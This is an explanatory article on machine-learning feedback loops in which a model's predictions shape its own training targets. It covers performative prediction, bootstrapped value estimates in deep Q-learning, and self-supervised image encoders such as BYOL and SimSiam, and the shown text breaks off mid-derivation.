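# Feedback Loops in Which a Model Generates Its Own Training Targets

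## How a model comes to produce its own training targets

Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, starts from examples with answers attached, such as photographs labeled with what they show or descriptions of houses with their sale prices. These answers are the training targets. A developer adjusts a model until its predictions come close to the targets, and the predictions cannot change the targets. In some learning systems, however, the target consists wholly or partly of a prediction made by the model itself or by an earlier version of it. With such a *self-generated target*, each round of training changes what the next round will treat as correct. This creates a feedback loop, which may or may not lead the model to accurate predictions.

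### Three routes into the target

A model produces its own targets most directly when the training rule computes them from the model's predictions. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), explains this with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later the car is stuck behind a slow truck, and the driver expects ten more. The driver could wait until the trip ends, find that this last part took 23 minutes, and correct the 15 towards 23. But the driver could also correct it while still behind the truck, towards 20, by adding the ten minutes that have passed to the ten still expected. Researchers call the second method *bootstrapping*, which in reinforcement learning means computing the target for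 one value estimate from another value estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play video games this way. They noted that their targets depended on the network's own weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, whereas the targets in supervised learning are "fixed before learning begins".

A model can also write the labels. Developers sometimes arrange this on purpose: they run a model over unlabelled data, keep its answers, and train on these *pseudo-labels* as if they were true. It can also happen without anyone intending it. Around 2010, translation systems learned from web pages that existed in two languages, while free translation tools were adding more and more such pages to the web. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*,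 searched the source code of the pages they had collected for signs of translation plug-ins. In the three worst cases, all paired with English, the plug-ins accounted for 50.6% of the Tagalog material, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9% of the Galician. A translation system that trains on its predecessor's output learns the predecessor's mistakes as correct translations. (Their proposed remedy was to hide a statistical watermark in the translations, so that a developer could recognise its own output and throw it away.)

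The most indirect route is through people's reactions to the model's predictions. Suppose a website estimates a house's value, the buyer and seller settle near that estimate, and the sale price goes into the next training set. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) mentions a case of this kind, in which a model of house prices learns partly from its own predictions. This feedback is harder to notice than a web page full of machine translation, because each label is a price someone really paid.

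Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. This influence can make the prediction more or less likely to come true, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Sometimes people make a prediction in order to prevent the predicted outcome. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a job centre in Bavaria that offers training to people whom a model rates as likely to stay unemployed for a long time. If the training works, the model's predictions about them turn out wrong, and its next training set will contain people with high-risk profiles who found jobs.

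### The loop as one line of arithmetic

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a model of such loops that is simple enough to work through by hand, using the example of a video platform. In round t, the platform's model predicts that a visitor will spend f(t) minutes on a certain video, whose true quality, also measured in minutes, is f*. Because the platform promotes videos with high predictions, the time that visitors actually spend depends on both f* and f(t). Hardt assumes that on average it equals a·f* + b·f(t).

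Now the platform retrains on the new watch times. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is simply the average, so the next model predicts

f(t+1) = a·f* + b·f(t).

Here f* is the *outside signal*, the part of the target that does not depend on the model, and a is the weight on that signal. The *feedback strength* b is how much the next target moves when the current prediction moves by one unit.

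A *fixed point* is a model that does not change when it is retrained on its own targets. It satisfies f = a·f* + b·f, so f = a·f*/(1 − b), provided that b is not exactly 1. Subtracting this fixed point from both sides of the update rule shows that each round multiplies a prediction's distance from the fixed point by b, so after t rounds the distance is b^t times what it was at the start.

Suppose a video's true quality is 10 minutes and the first model predicts 2, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Nine tenths of the weight in each new target falls on the last prediction, but the fixed point is still the true quality, 0.1 × 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The predictions climb towards it, from 2 to 2.8 to 3.52, and the error falls from 8 minutes to 3.8 after seven rounds and below one minute after twenty. Hardt draws the same conclusion for a platform on which clicks are 90% ranking and 10% quality. This happens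 because the model's influence only carries over the last round's error, slightly reduced each time, while the outside signal pushes in the same direction every round.

The loop reaches the exact value only because a and b add up to 1 here. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a similar rule for probabilities, with the same condition. In that rule, the true probability moves part of the way from its original value to the published forecast, and a long way in self-fulfilling cases such as inflation forecasts. If a and b don't add up to 1, the loop can settle on a wrong number. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the prediction for the ten-minute video ends up at 5 minutes; with b = 0.95 it ends up at 20. The predictions for all videos are then off by the same factor, so the videos are still ranked correctly.

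Hardt also shows that the platform can calculate the fixed point after two rounds of retraining, without waiting for the loop to reach it, as long as a and b stay constant and the averages are exact. The ratio of two successive changes in the prediction equals b. In the run above, the changes are 0.8 and 0.72, so b is 0.9. The platform can then calculate the outside part (1 minute) and the fixed point (10 minutes).

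### Other values, other endings

Changing the two numbers changes the loop's outcome. The figures below are in minutes. The third row is about predicted delays on a road, and the other rows are about watch time.

| Outside part, a·f* | b | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 | settles at 10 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 21.1 | runs away |
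| 21 | −1.1 | 12 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 15.2 | swings ever wider |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | entrenches the error |
| 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | collapses to 0 |

*Settling* means converging to a fixed point that does not depend on where training began. In this model, that happens whenever b is strictly between −1 and 1.

With b = 1.1 the loop *runs away* because each round enlarges the last deviation, and the prediction grows without limit or moves to an extreme. A fixed point still exists, at an impossible −10 minutes, but predictions that start anywhere else move away from it. Even a model that begins at the correct 10 minutes predicts 12 in the next round and 42 after ten rounds. At b = 1 exactly, with a still at 0.1, there is no fixed point, and the prediction rises by one minute per round. Real watch times cannot grow forever because a video has an end, so in practice a runaway loop stops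 at the first limit it reaches. Hardt's remedy for strong feedback is to penalize large predictions during training.

The traffic service is a better example of negative feedback than the video platform. Suppose a road would have a 21-minute delay if the service predicted none, and each predicted minute keeps enough drivers away to cut the actual delay by 1.1 minutes. A forecast of 10 minutes would then come true. But a forecast of 12 produces a delay of 7.8 minutes. Retraining on 7.8 lowers the forecast, which brings drivers back and raises the next delay to 12.4. The swings grow by a tenth each round until round 17, when the service predicts an impossible negative delay. If drivers reacted half as strongly (b = −0.55), the swings would shrink each round and the forecasts would settle at about 13.5 minutes.

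When a = 0 and b = 1, no outside signal enters, each target equals the last prediction, and every number is a fixed point. If the model predicts that visitors will watch the video for 2 minutes, they watch for 2 minutes, and the new data match the prediction exactly. Any error in the prediction is then *entrenched*, meaning that it is kept or strengthened because the targets now agree with it. No accuracy check on the platform's own data could reveal the error, because the check would compare the prediction with data that agree with it.

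That stability depends on exact averages. A real platform sees a limited number of visitors, so each round's average is slightly off, and with a = 0 and b = 1 the next model starts from that error. Suppose the typical error is half a minute. Independent errors accumulate with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds the prediction has typically moved about 5 minutes up or down from where it began. This movement away from the truth, as small errors add up with nothing to correct them, is called *drift*. Even a weak outside signal limits it: with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, errors of the same size leave the prediction typically about 1.1 minutes from the truth, no matter how long the loop runs.

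*Collapse* means ending in a degenerate state, such as giving the same output for every input or losing rare cases. The last row of the table shows a simple example. With no outside signal and b at 0.9, the values for the two-minute and ten-minute videos both fall to zero. The loop does settle, since it reaches the same fixed point from every start, but that fixed point contains no information about the videos.

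### Forecasts that change events

Social scientists worried about such loops long before anyone retrained a model. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because people would act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named the opposite case, in which a false belief makes itself true. His example is a sound bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it will. By contrast, he remarks, predictions about Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He also saw that the false belief becomes entrenched, because whoever spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof, and he called the result a "reign of error". He called a prediction that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy" but set that case aside.

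In 1954 Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern for election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did so for prices. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a graph that has the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve of outcomes cannot start below the diagonal at the left edge or end above it at the right edge, so an unbroken curve must touch the diagonal somewhere. A forecast at that point comes true after publication.

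This shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that retraining will reach it or that it is the only one. The road with b = −1.1 has a correct forecast at 10 minutes, but retraining moves the forecast away from it. Merton's bank has two correct forecasts, because it survives if everyone expects it to survive and fails if everyone expects it to fail. A straight-line rule with b different from 1 cannot have two fixed points, so the one-number model cannot describe a bank run. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data.

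### What one number leaves out

The argument of 1954 requires outcomes to change continuously with the forecast, so it does not cover cases where people respond abruptly at a threshold. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the predicted delay exceeds ten minutes, leaving it empty, and otherwise all take it and wait twenty minutes. No single forecast is then correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can still be right on average, however abruptly people respond, and can find suitable forecasts efficiently. On this road, the service could toss a coin to decide whether to announce slightly more or slightly less than ten minutes. The delays would average ten minutes, as forecast, but each would be either zero or twenty. Perdomo's general criticism is that forecasts can pass demanding tests of this kind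 while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

Feedback also differs from item to item. Suppose one video is worth 10 minutes and has b = 0.9, while another is worth 6 but has b = 0.95 because it sits in a part of the site where promotion matters more. With a = 0.1 for both, the better video settles at 10 and the worse one at 12, so the stable ranking is wrong. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and the stable predictions may then no longer correspond to true quality.

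Predictions usually affect one another's targets. Suppose two equally good videos compete for the same slot, and each predicted minute for one adds 0.9 minutes to its own next target and subtracts 0.3 minutes from the other's. Each video considered alone has a feedback strength of 0.9, which is below 1. But the average of the two predictions has a feedback strength of 0.6 and the difference between them has a feedback strength of 1.2, so the average settles while the difference keeps growing. A difference of one minute, perhaps due to chance in the first week's data, grows to more than six minutes after ten rounds. With many predictions, b becomes a matrix, and the loop converges from every starting point only if all the matrix's eigenvalues (its feedback strengths along particular combinations of predictions) are less than 1 in magnitude.

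The most consequential omission is the case where some items receive no outside signal. Hardt lets deployment change how often each kind of item appears in the data, but he assumes that no kind disappears. Platforms break this assumption whenever they stop showing something. In the earlier example of the video worth 10 minutes, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the platform might show only videos with a predicted watch time of at least 3 minutes. If the first model predicts 4 minutes, the prediction rises to 4.6 and continues towards 10. If the first model predicts 2, nobody sees the video, so no watch times come in and the prediction stays at 2.

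## Value estimates trained on value estimates in deep Q-learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Mnih and colleagues used it to train their Atari-playing network. The learner starts in some *state* s, such as the current screen of a game. It takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It aims to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives in 100 steps counts for about 0.37 points now.

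The *value* Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and the best available actions from then on. A learner that knew these values could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest one. Q-learning estimates them by moving Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The reward r is the outside signal, and the rest of the target is the learner's own estimate. The estimate usually makes up most of the number. If a game pays one point per step forever and γ is 0.99, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and only 1 of those 100 points comes from the reward in the current step.

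### Why a table of values settles

Suppose the learner stores a separate value for every state-action pair and updates the whole table at once, averaging exactly over all possible outcomes. Take any two such tables whose entries differ by at most d. The rewards are the same for both, so they cancel when one set of targets is subtracted from the other. The highest entries for the next state also differ by at most d, because changing every entry by at most d cannot change the maximum by more than d. These maximums are multiplied by the discount factor γ, so the two sets of targets differ by at most γd. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the same proof for a variant with a smoothed maximum.

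Suppose one of the two tables contains the true values. The update leaves that table unchanged, so each round multiplies the largest error in the other table by at most γ, whatever numbers it started with. With γ = 0.99, this bound on the error halves about every 69 rounds. The discount plays the same role as the feedback strength b did for the video platform. Because it is below 1, the influence of the starting numbers fades, and the estimates approach the values determined by the rewards.

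In practice, a learner updates one table entry at a time, from whatever it experiences. It still converges to the true values if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. There is no such general guarantee without a table, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

### Two states that share a weight

Atari games have far too many possible screens to store their values in a table. A neural network instead computes all the values from a shared set of weights, so an update for one screen also changes the estimates for others, including the screen whose estimate was used to compute the target.

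*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the danger with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Neither gives any reward, so both true values are 0. The learner represents each state with a single number, its *feature*, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. It estimates a state's value by multiplying the feature by a weight w, which gives w and 2w. Both estimates would be correct if w were 0.

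Each update changes w by the product of the step size, the gap between target and estimate, and the feature. Suppose γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.1, and w starts at 10. At state 1 the estimate is 10 and the target is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, so w rises to 10.8. But this also raises the estimate for state 2 to 21.6, which raises the target for state 1 to 19.44, so the gap grows from 8 to 8.64. Each update at state 1 multiplies w by 1.08, so 100 of them make w about 2,200 times as large. The feedback strength at state 1 is 1.8, because raising the estimate by one point raises its target by 1.8.

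Updates at state 2 shrink w instead. The estimate there is 20 and the target is 18, so w falls from 10 to 9.6, a factor of 0.96. One update at each state still makes w grow, since 1.08 × 0.96 is about 1.037. Two updates at state 2 for each one at state 1 barely shrink it, by about half a percent per round. A learner that followed the process would pass through state 1 once and then stay in state 2, so it would make many more than two updates there. The weight grows without limit only if something makes the learner return to state 1 too often.

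Sutton and Barto call the combination that causes this failure the *deadly triad*: bootstrapping, function approximation (computing values from shared weights) and off-policy learning (learning about one strategy from data that another strategy produced). The failure in the example requires all three. Without bootstrapping, the learner would use the actual total of zero as its target, and each update at state 1 would multiply w by 0.9. With a separate entry for each state, updates at state 1 could not affect state 2. With data in the natural proportions, the updates at state 2 would outweigh those at state 1.

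Deep Q-learning has all three ingredients. Its targets assume that the learner will take the best action next, but the learner sometimes acts at random to explore. It also trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that includes actions chosen by its earlier versions.

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives the best-known example of such a failure. The usual textbook version has seven states, no rewards and eight weights, which are more than enough to represent the true values, all zero. Six states have estimates of the form 2wᵢ + w₈, each with its own wᵢ, and the seventh has w₇ + 2w₈. The learner evaluates the strategy of always moving to the seventh state, but its data come from a strategy that makes this move one time in seven and otherwise jumps to one of the other six states at random. It therefore updates all seven states equally often. The weight w₈ counts once in the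 six states and twice in the state they lead to, just like w in the smaller example. Six updates push w₈ away from zero for each one that pulls it back, and the weights grow without limit. This happens even if the learner uses exact averages over all the states, so sampling error is not the cause.

More flexibility can help. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second adjustable number u to the two-state example, making the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and updated both states equally often. The values first grew as before, but then converged to zero because u rises along with w. With γ = 0.9, by the time u is near 3, the features are in effect 4 and 5, so the second state's estimate is only 1.25 times the first's, and the updates at state 2 outweigh those at state 1. Deep networks have millions of adjustable numbers, so they might recover in a similar way.

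### The maximum of noisy estimates

Taking the maximum in the target adds another error, which does not depend on shared weights. If a state has ten actions that are all worth 0, and the estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions, the excess is 0.56. It grows slowly with the number of actions. Kang derives a formula for errors with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail. When the actions are equally good, the excess is the natural logarithm of their number, or 2.3 for ten actions and 4.6 for a hundred.

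Bootstrapping passes this excess on to earlier states, where taking another maximum adds to it. If every state had ten such actions and the errors never shrank, the estimates would settle too high by 1.54 × γ/(1 − γ). That is about 14 points for γ = 0.9 and 152 points for γ = 0.99, although every true value is zero. This calculation is pessimistic because a learner that averages over many samples reduces its errors, but it shows why a small bias matters much more inside the loop than in ordinary regression.

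The excess would be harmless if it were the same for all actions, because the best action would still have the highest estimate. But estimates are usually noisier for actions the learner has seldom tried, so these actions have the highest estimate more often than they should.

### Changing the target

*Double Q-learning*, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, reduces this bias by using one set of estimates to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the expected excess in the ten-action example is zero, because an overestimate in the first set does not make an overestimate in the second more likely. Deep Q-learning usually takes the two sets from a network and a slightly older copy of it. These share some of their errors, so some of the excess remains.

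This older copy is called a *target network*, and Mnih and colleagues used one in the 2015 version of their Atari system. The term applies to any slowly updated copy of a network that supplies the targets for the faster one, including the copies that some image encoders learn from. While the copy stays fixed, updates to the learner do not change the targets, so training is ordinary regression. Suppose the learner in the two-state example updates only state 1 and refreshes the copy every 100 updates. With w at 10, the target stays at 18 until w has practically reached it. The refresh then raises the target to 32.4. The weight now grows 1.8-fold per 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold, but it still grows without bound. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise found that a target network slows the divergence in this example without stopping it.

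Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that a slow target network guarantees convergence when combined with ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Their proof covers off-policy learners whose estimates are weighted sums of features, provided that the features are not too large and the algorithm keeps the target network's weights within a fixed bound. In the two-state example, if the target network's weight is θ, a penalty of strength η makes w settle at 1.8θ/(1 + η) instead of 1.8θ, so the weights shrink rather than grow when η is above 0.8.

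The penalty pulls all estimates towards zero, which is correct in this example but seldom elsewhere. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, J. Zico Kolter showed in 2011 that the unpenalised fixed point can be arbitrarily far from the true values if the data come from a sufficiently different strategy and the weights cannot represent the values exactly. The penalised fixed point has a bounded error. In this setting, making the loop settle does not ensure that it settles near the true values.

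A learner can also bootstrap less by using an *n-step return*, which adds up the rewards from n consecutive steps before using an estimate. The estimate then enters the target with weight γⁿ instead of γ, or about 0.90 for γ = 0.99 and n = 10. In the two-state example, a seven-step target for state 1 is 0.9⁷ × 2w, or about 0.96w, so w shrinks even if the learner never updates state 2. But the rewards now depend on n − 1 further actions from the data, and if some of those were bad, the target undervalues the first action.

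### How often the values became unrealistic

These examples show that the loop can diverge. In 2018, Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often this happens in deep networks trained on 57 Atari games. They combined four ways of computing the target, three return lengths (1, 3 and 10 steps), four network sizes and several ways of sampling from the replay buffer, giving 336 settings. They ran each setting three times per game, for about 20 million frames. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could lie outside the range from −100 to 100. They called it *soft divergence* when an estimate left this range.

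No run produced estimates that grew without bound, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often climbed above a million and then came back below 100, much as they did in the two-state example with the extra parameter. Another variant, designed to separate the benefit of a target network from that of double Q-learning, used the older copy only to choose the action and the current network to evaluate it. This corrects the overestimation but lets the targets react immediately to each update. Soft divergence occurred in 33% of the runs with this variant, compared with about 10% for standard double Q-learning, which evaluates the action with the copy. Both the bias from the maximum and the immediate feedback therefore contributed to soft divergence.

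| Change | Soft divergence, plain Q-learning | Soft divergence, double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% → 21% | also fell |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% | about 10% throughout |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |

The results contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that larger networks would diverge less because they would behave more like tables. Larger networks still achieved better scores.

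With *prioritised replay*, the learner samples an experience more often if its estimate was far from its target. The two-state example suggests why this makes the loop less stable. The gap is 0.8w at state 1 and 0.2w at state 2. A learner that samples in proportion to the gap picks state 1 four times as often as state 2, and one that samples in proportion to the squared gap picks it sixteen times as often. Both would concentrate on state 1, where updates make the estimates worse.

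Runs with unrealistic values tended to score low, although some plain Q-learning runs with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because the actions were still ranked in roughly the right order. The setting with the best median score used plain Q-learning, ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay, so even the simplest target could work well when it depended less on the learner's own estimates. The runs were short and the networks small by later standards, and the percentages apply only to the settings the researchers chose to test.

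### Layer normalisation instead of a target network

A target network slows the spread of new information because the learner works with outdated estimates. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that adding *layer normalisation* to the learner's network can make the target network unnecessary. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs from each output, then divides by their standard deviation. After suitable scaling, the vector of outputs has a length of at most 1, whatever the input.

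In the two-state example, w diverged because state 2 had a feature twice as large as state 1's. Normalisation rules out such differences in size. If every state's feature vector has length at most 1, and state 1's has length exactly 1, an update at state 1 changes the estimate for state 2 by no more than it changes the estimate for state 1. The target therefore changes by at most γ times as much as the estimate for state 1.

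That argument covers repeated updates at a single state. For the general case, Gallici and colleagues split the possible instability into a part due to off-policy data and a part due to the network's nonlinearity. The nonlinear part goes to zero as a normalised layer becomes wider. The off-policy part remains, but it stays below a limit that no longer depends on how different the two strategies are, so a small penalty on the weights can offset it. They proved that a sufficiently wide network with normalisation and this penalty converges without a target network or a replay buffer, under standard assumptions such as bounded weights and gradually decreasing step sizes. The theorem does not guarantee that the values at the fixed point are correct.

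The method converged on Baird's counterexample. Most of the improvement came from the normalisation, and the penalty made little difference by itself. In all the other experiments, normalisation was enough without the penalty. PQN, a simplified deep Q-learning algorithm from the same work, plays many copies of a game in parallel and trains on the fresh experience. It reached human-level scores in 40 of the 57 Atari games. It matched the median score of Rainbow, an algorithm that combines many of the earlier stabilising techniques, and was about 50 times faster, although it needed somewhat more game experience.

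PQN's success still comes partly from weaker bootstrapping. Its targets mix the learner's next estimate with longer returns, and a parameter λ sets the weight on the longer returns. In a ten-game test, λ = 0.65 worked far better than λ = 0, the ordinary one-step target. By contrast, adding a replay buffer of a million experiences did not change final performance and made training about six times slower.

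### Errors that add up over long tasks

A loop can give poor value estimates even without runaway growth. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using a task called the combination lock, a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the learner one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The learner loses one point per step until it reaches the end. They compared one-step with 64-step targets on locks with between 256 and 4,096 states, using no discount and data that covered all states evenly.

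Although the two methods had similar gaps between estimates and targets, the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and its performance fell faster as the lock became longer. The learner's errors increased with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all. The problem could not be seen in the training loss, the average squared gap, because the loss is calculated only from the learner's own estimates and the rewards.

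Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give the arithmetic behind this in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*. When an agent follows a fixed strategy along a chain of states, with a known value at the end and no discount, the error in each estimate equals the gap between that estimate and its one-step target, plus the error in the next estimate. The next estimate's error breaks down in the same way, so the error at the start equals the sum of all the gaps. In a chain of 1,000 steps with a typical gap of 0.1, the gaps add up to about 3.2 if they are random and unrelated, and to 100 if they all have the same sign.

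Discounting limits the sum. With γ = 0.99, the same gaps produce a typical error of at most 0.7 if they are random and 10 if they all have the same sign. But discounting also makes distant rewards hard to detect. At that γ, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so a learner cannot simply lower γ when a task is long.

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data would solve the problem. They generated up to a billion steps of simulated robot behaviour for each of four difficult tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the hardest, in which a robot arm must rearrange eight cubes. Using a network with 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than the original, did not fix this. Replacing one-step with n-step targets in one of the methods, with everything else the same, greatly improved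 the results on many of the tasks.

Error accumulation was only part of the difficulty. On the eight-cube task, longer returns were not enough, and the learner needed a separate high-level strategy to set intermediate goals. No method mastered all four tasks, even with a billion steps.

### Using long returns selectively

Longer returns reduce the number of gaps that add up, but they bring in the effects of bad actions from the data. Xu and colleagues describe this trade-off with a formula. For a task with H steps and n-step targets, the squared error at the start is approximately

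(H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · A²,

where L is the average squared gap and A is the average amount by which an action in the data is worse than the learner's own choice. Suppose H is 1,000, L is 1 for every n, and A is 0.03. The typical error is then 31.6 with one-step targets, 26.9 with two-step targets and 29.8 with 64-step targets. If the data contained only the best actions, 64-step targets would reduce the error to about 4. The best return length thus depends on the quality of the data, which can change from one step to the next.

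*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps the one-step target and uses longer stretches of experience only as bounds. The best possible strategy must be worth at least as much, on average, as the rewards from a recorded stretch of actions plus the value of the state it led to. The algorithm therefore penalizes an estimate that is lower than the observed rewards plus the estimate at the end of the stretch. It also penalizes a later estimate that is so high that it would make the observed path better than the best action at an earlier state. Bad actions in the data do no harm here, because a low return does not violate a lower bound.

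They tested this on a simulated humanoid that must navigate a giant maze, which takes thousands of steps and gives a signal only at the goal. One-step learning never succeeded. N-step learning did best with n = 4, succeeding 38.4% of the time, but its success rate fell to 6.1% with n = 64. The new algorithm reached 75.7% with stretches of 64 steps. The rewards in this task are −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive. Yet in 14 of 15 one-step runs the average estimate rose above zero, and the estimates eventually exceeded 900, despite a slowly updated target network. With the penalties, the estimates stayed in the possible range.

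Each bound compares one of the learner's estimates with another, so the bounds are only partly an outside signal. They also hold only on average, so in a random environment a lucky stretch of experience can push an estimate too high. Abraham and colleagues checked this by adding random noise to the actions, and their algorithm did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level they tried.

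Xu and colleagues instead decide at each step whether to extend the return. Their algorithm compares the recorded action with several alternatives sampled from a model that imitates the data. If the learner estimates that the recorded action is at least as good as the best alternative, the algorithm adds the next reward to the target. Otherwise it stops adding rewards and uses an estimate for the rest of the return.

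On combination locks with perfect data, the one-step learner's error grew about a thousandfold as the lock went from 512 to 4,096 states. Gaps of constant size could explain at most an eightfold increase, so the gaps must have grown much larger too. The 64-step learner avoided this problem but failed when the data contained even a few wrong actions. The selective algorithm had a lower error than both at every length. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, its average success rate was 74%, compared with 49% for the best method with a fixed return length and 62% for the algorithm of Abraham and colleagues. A version without the comparison step did worst on average. On the giant humanoid maze, the selective algorithm succeeded only 28% of the time, well below what Abraham and colleagues had reported under different training settings.

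The algorithm seldom used long returns. In the robot tasks, 77% of its targets covered a single step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six, although up to sixteen were available. Its advantage came from extending targets in the right places, which it chooses using the same estimates it is training. If those estimates wrongly rank a bad action above the alternatives, the target will include that action's consequences.

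## Image encoders trained to match their own outputs

In deep Q-learning, every target includes a reward, which comes from outside the learner. Some image encoders learn from targets that contain nothing comparable. An *encoder* is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), which other programs can use to classify the image or find objects in it. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced one such method, BYOL, in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. It trains an encoder to match its own outputs without any labels.

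### How BYOL works

Each training step takes a photograph and makes two altered views of it, using random crops, flips, colour changes and blurring. An *online network* turns the first view into a vector. A *target network*, an idea borrowed from reinforcement learning, does the same with the second view. The target network's weights are a moving average of the online network's weights. A small third network, the *predictor*, is trained to predict the target network's vector from the online network's vector. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the target network's vector after both are scaled to length 1, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions. The calculation is then repeated with the two views swapped.

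Training adjusts only the online network and the predictor, moving the prediction towards the target. It treats the target as a constant, a rule called *stop-gradient*. After each step, the target network's weights move towards the online network's, at first by 0.4% of the gap.

The idea for BYOL came from an experiment with a target network that had random weights and never changed. Grill and colleagues tested encoders by training a simple classifier on their outputs for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier was right 1.4% of the time with the random network's outputs, and 18.8% of the time with the outputs of a second network that had learned to predict the random ones. This suggested that the improved network might supply better targets for another round of training, and BYOL does this continuously. It reached 74.3%, compared with 76.5% for the same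 architecture trained with labels in a comparable set-up.

This success is puzzling because both networks could give the same vector for every image, which would make the prediction perfect and the loss zero. This collapse is a fixed point, since further training would change nothing. Earlier *contrastive* methods prevented it by also pushing the vectors of different images apart, but BYOL's loss has no term that does this.

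### Removing the parts one at a time

In runs of 300 epochs (passes through the training images), BYOL scored 72.5%. Without the predictor it scored 0.2%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. It scored 0.3% when the target network was an exact copy of the online network at every step, but a higher learning rate for the predictor raised that to 66.5%, so BYOL can learn without a slowly updated target.

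*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, a method that has no slow target. A single network processes both views, and the stop-gradient applies to whichever output is serving as the target. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy after 100 epochs. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, all outputs became the same, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%.

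Removing the predictor also gave 0.1% accuracy, because each output serves once as the prediction and once as the target. Without a predictor, the two outputs therefore still move towards each other, but half as strongly as they would with no stop-gradient. Chen and He also tested whether batch normalisation, which rescales outputs using averages over many images, was preventing collapse. Removing it from the layers after the main encoder cut accuracy to 34.6%, but the outputs did not collapse.

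### Why the outputs need not shrink

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) explained these results with a linear model. In its simplest version, an image is a single number with variance 1, and each view adds independent noise with variance σ². The network multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. If σ² is 1, half the variance in each view is noise, and the best prediction of the target from the other view is w/2 times that view.

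Without a predictor, the network can make this prediction only by halving its own w. The smaller w then produces the next target, so w has to halve again. This is a feedback loop with strength b = 0.5 and no outside signal, so w shrinks toward zero, just as the watch-time predictions did when a was 0 and b was 0.9. A predictor with p = 0.5 can do the halving instead, which makes the prediction right and lets w stay as it is, whatever its size.

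The stop-gradient matters for a different reason. Without it, training would minimise the average squared gap between prediction and target, which is

w² · [(1 − p)² + p² + 1].

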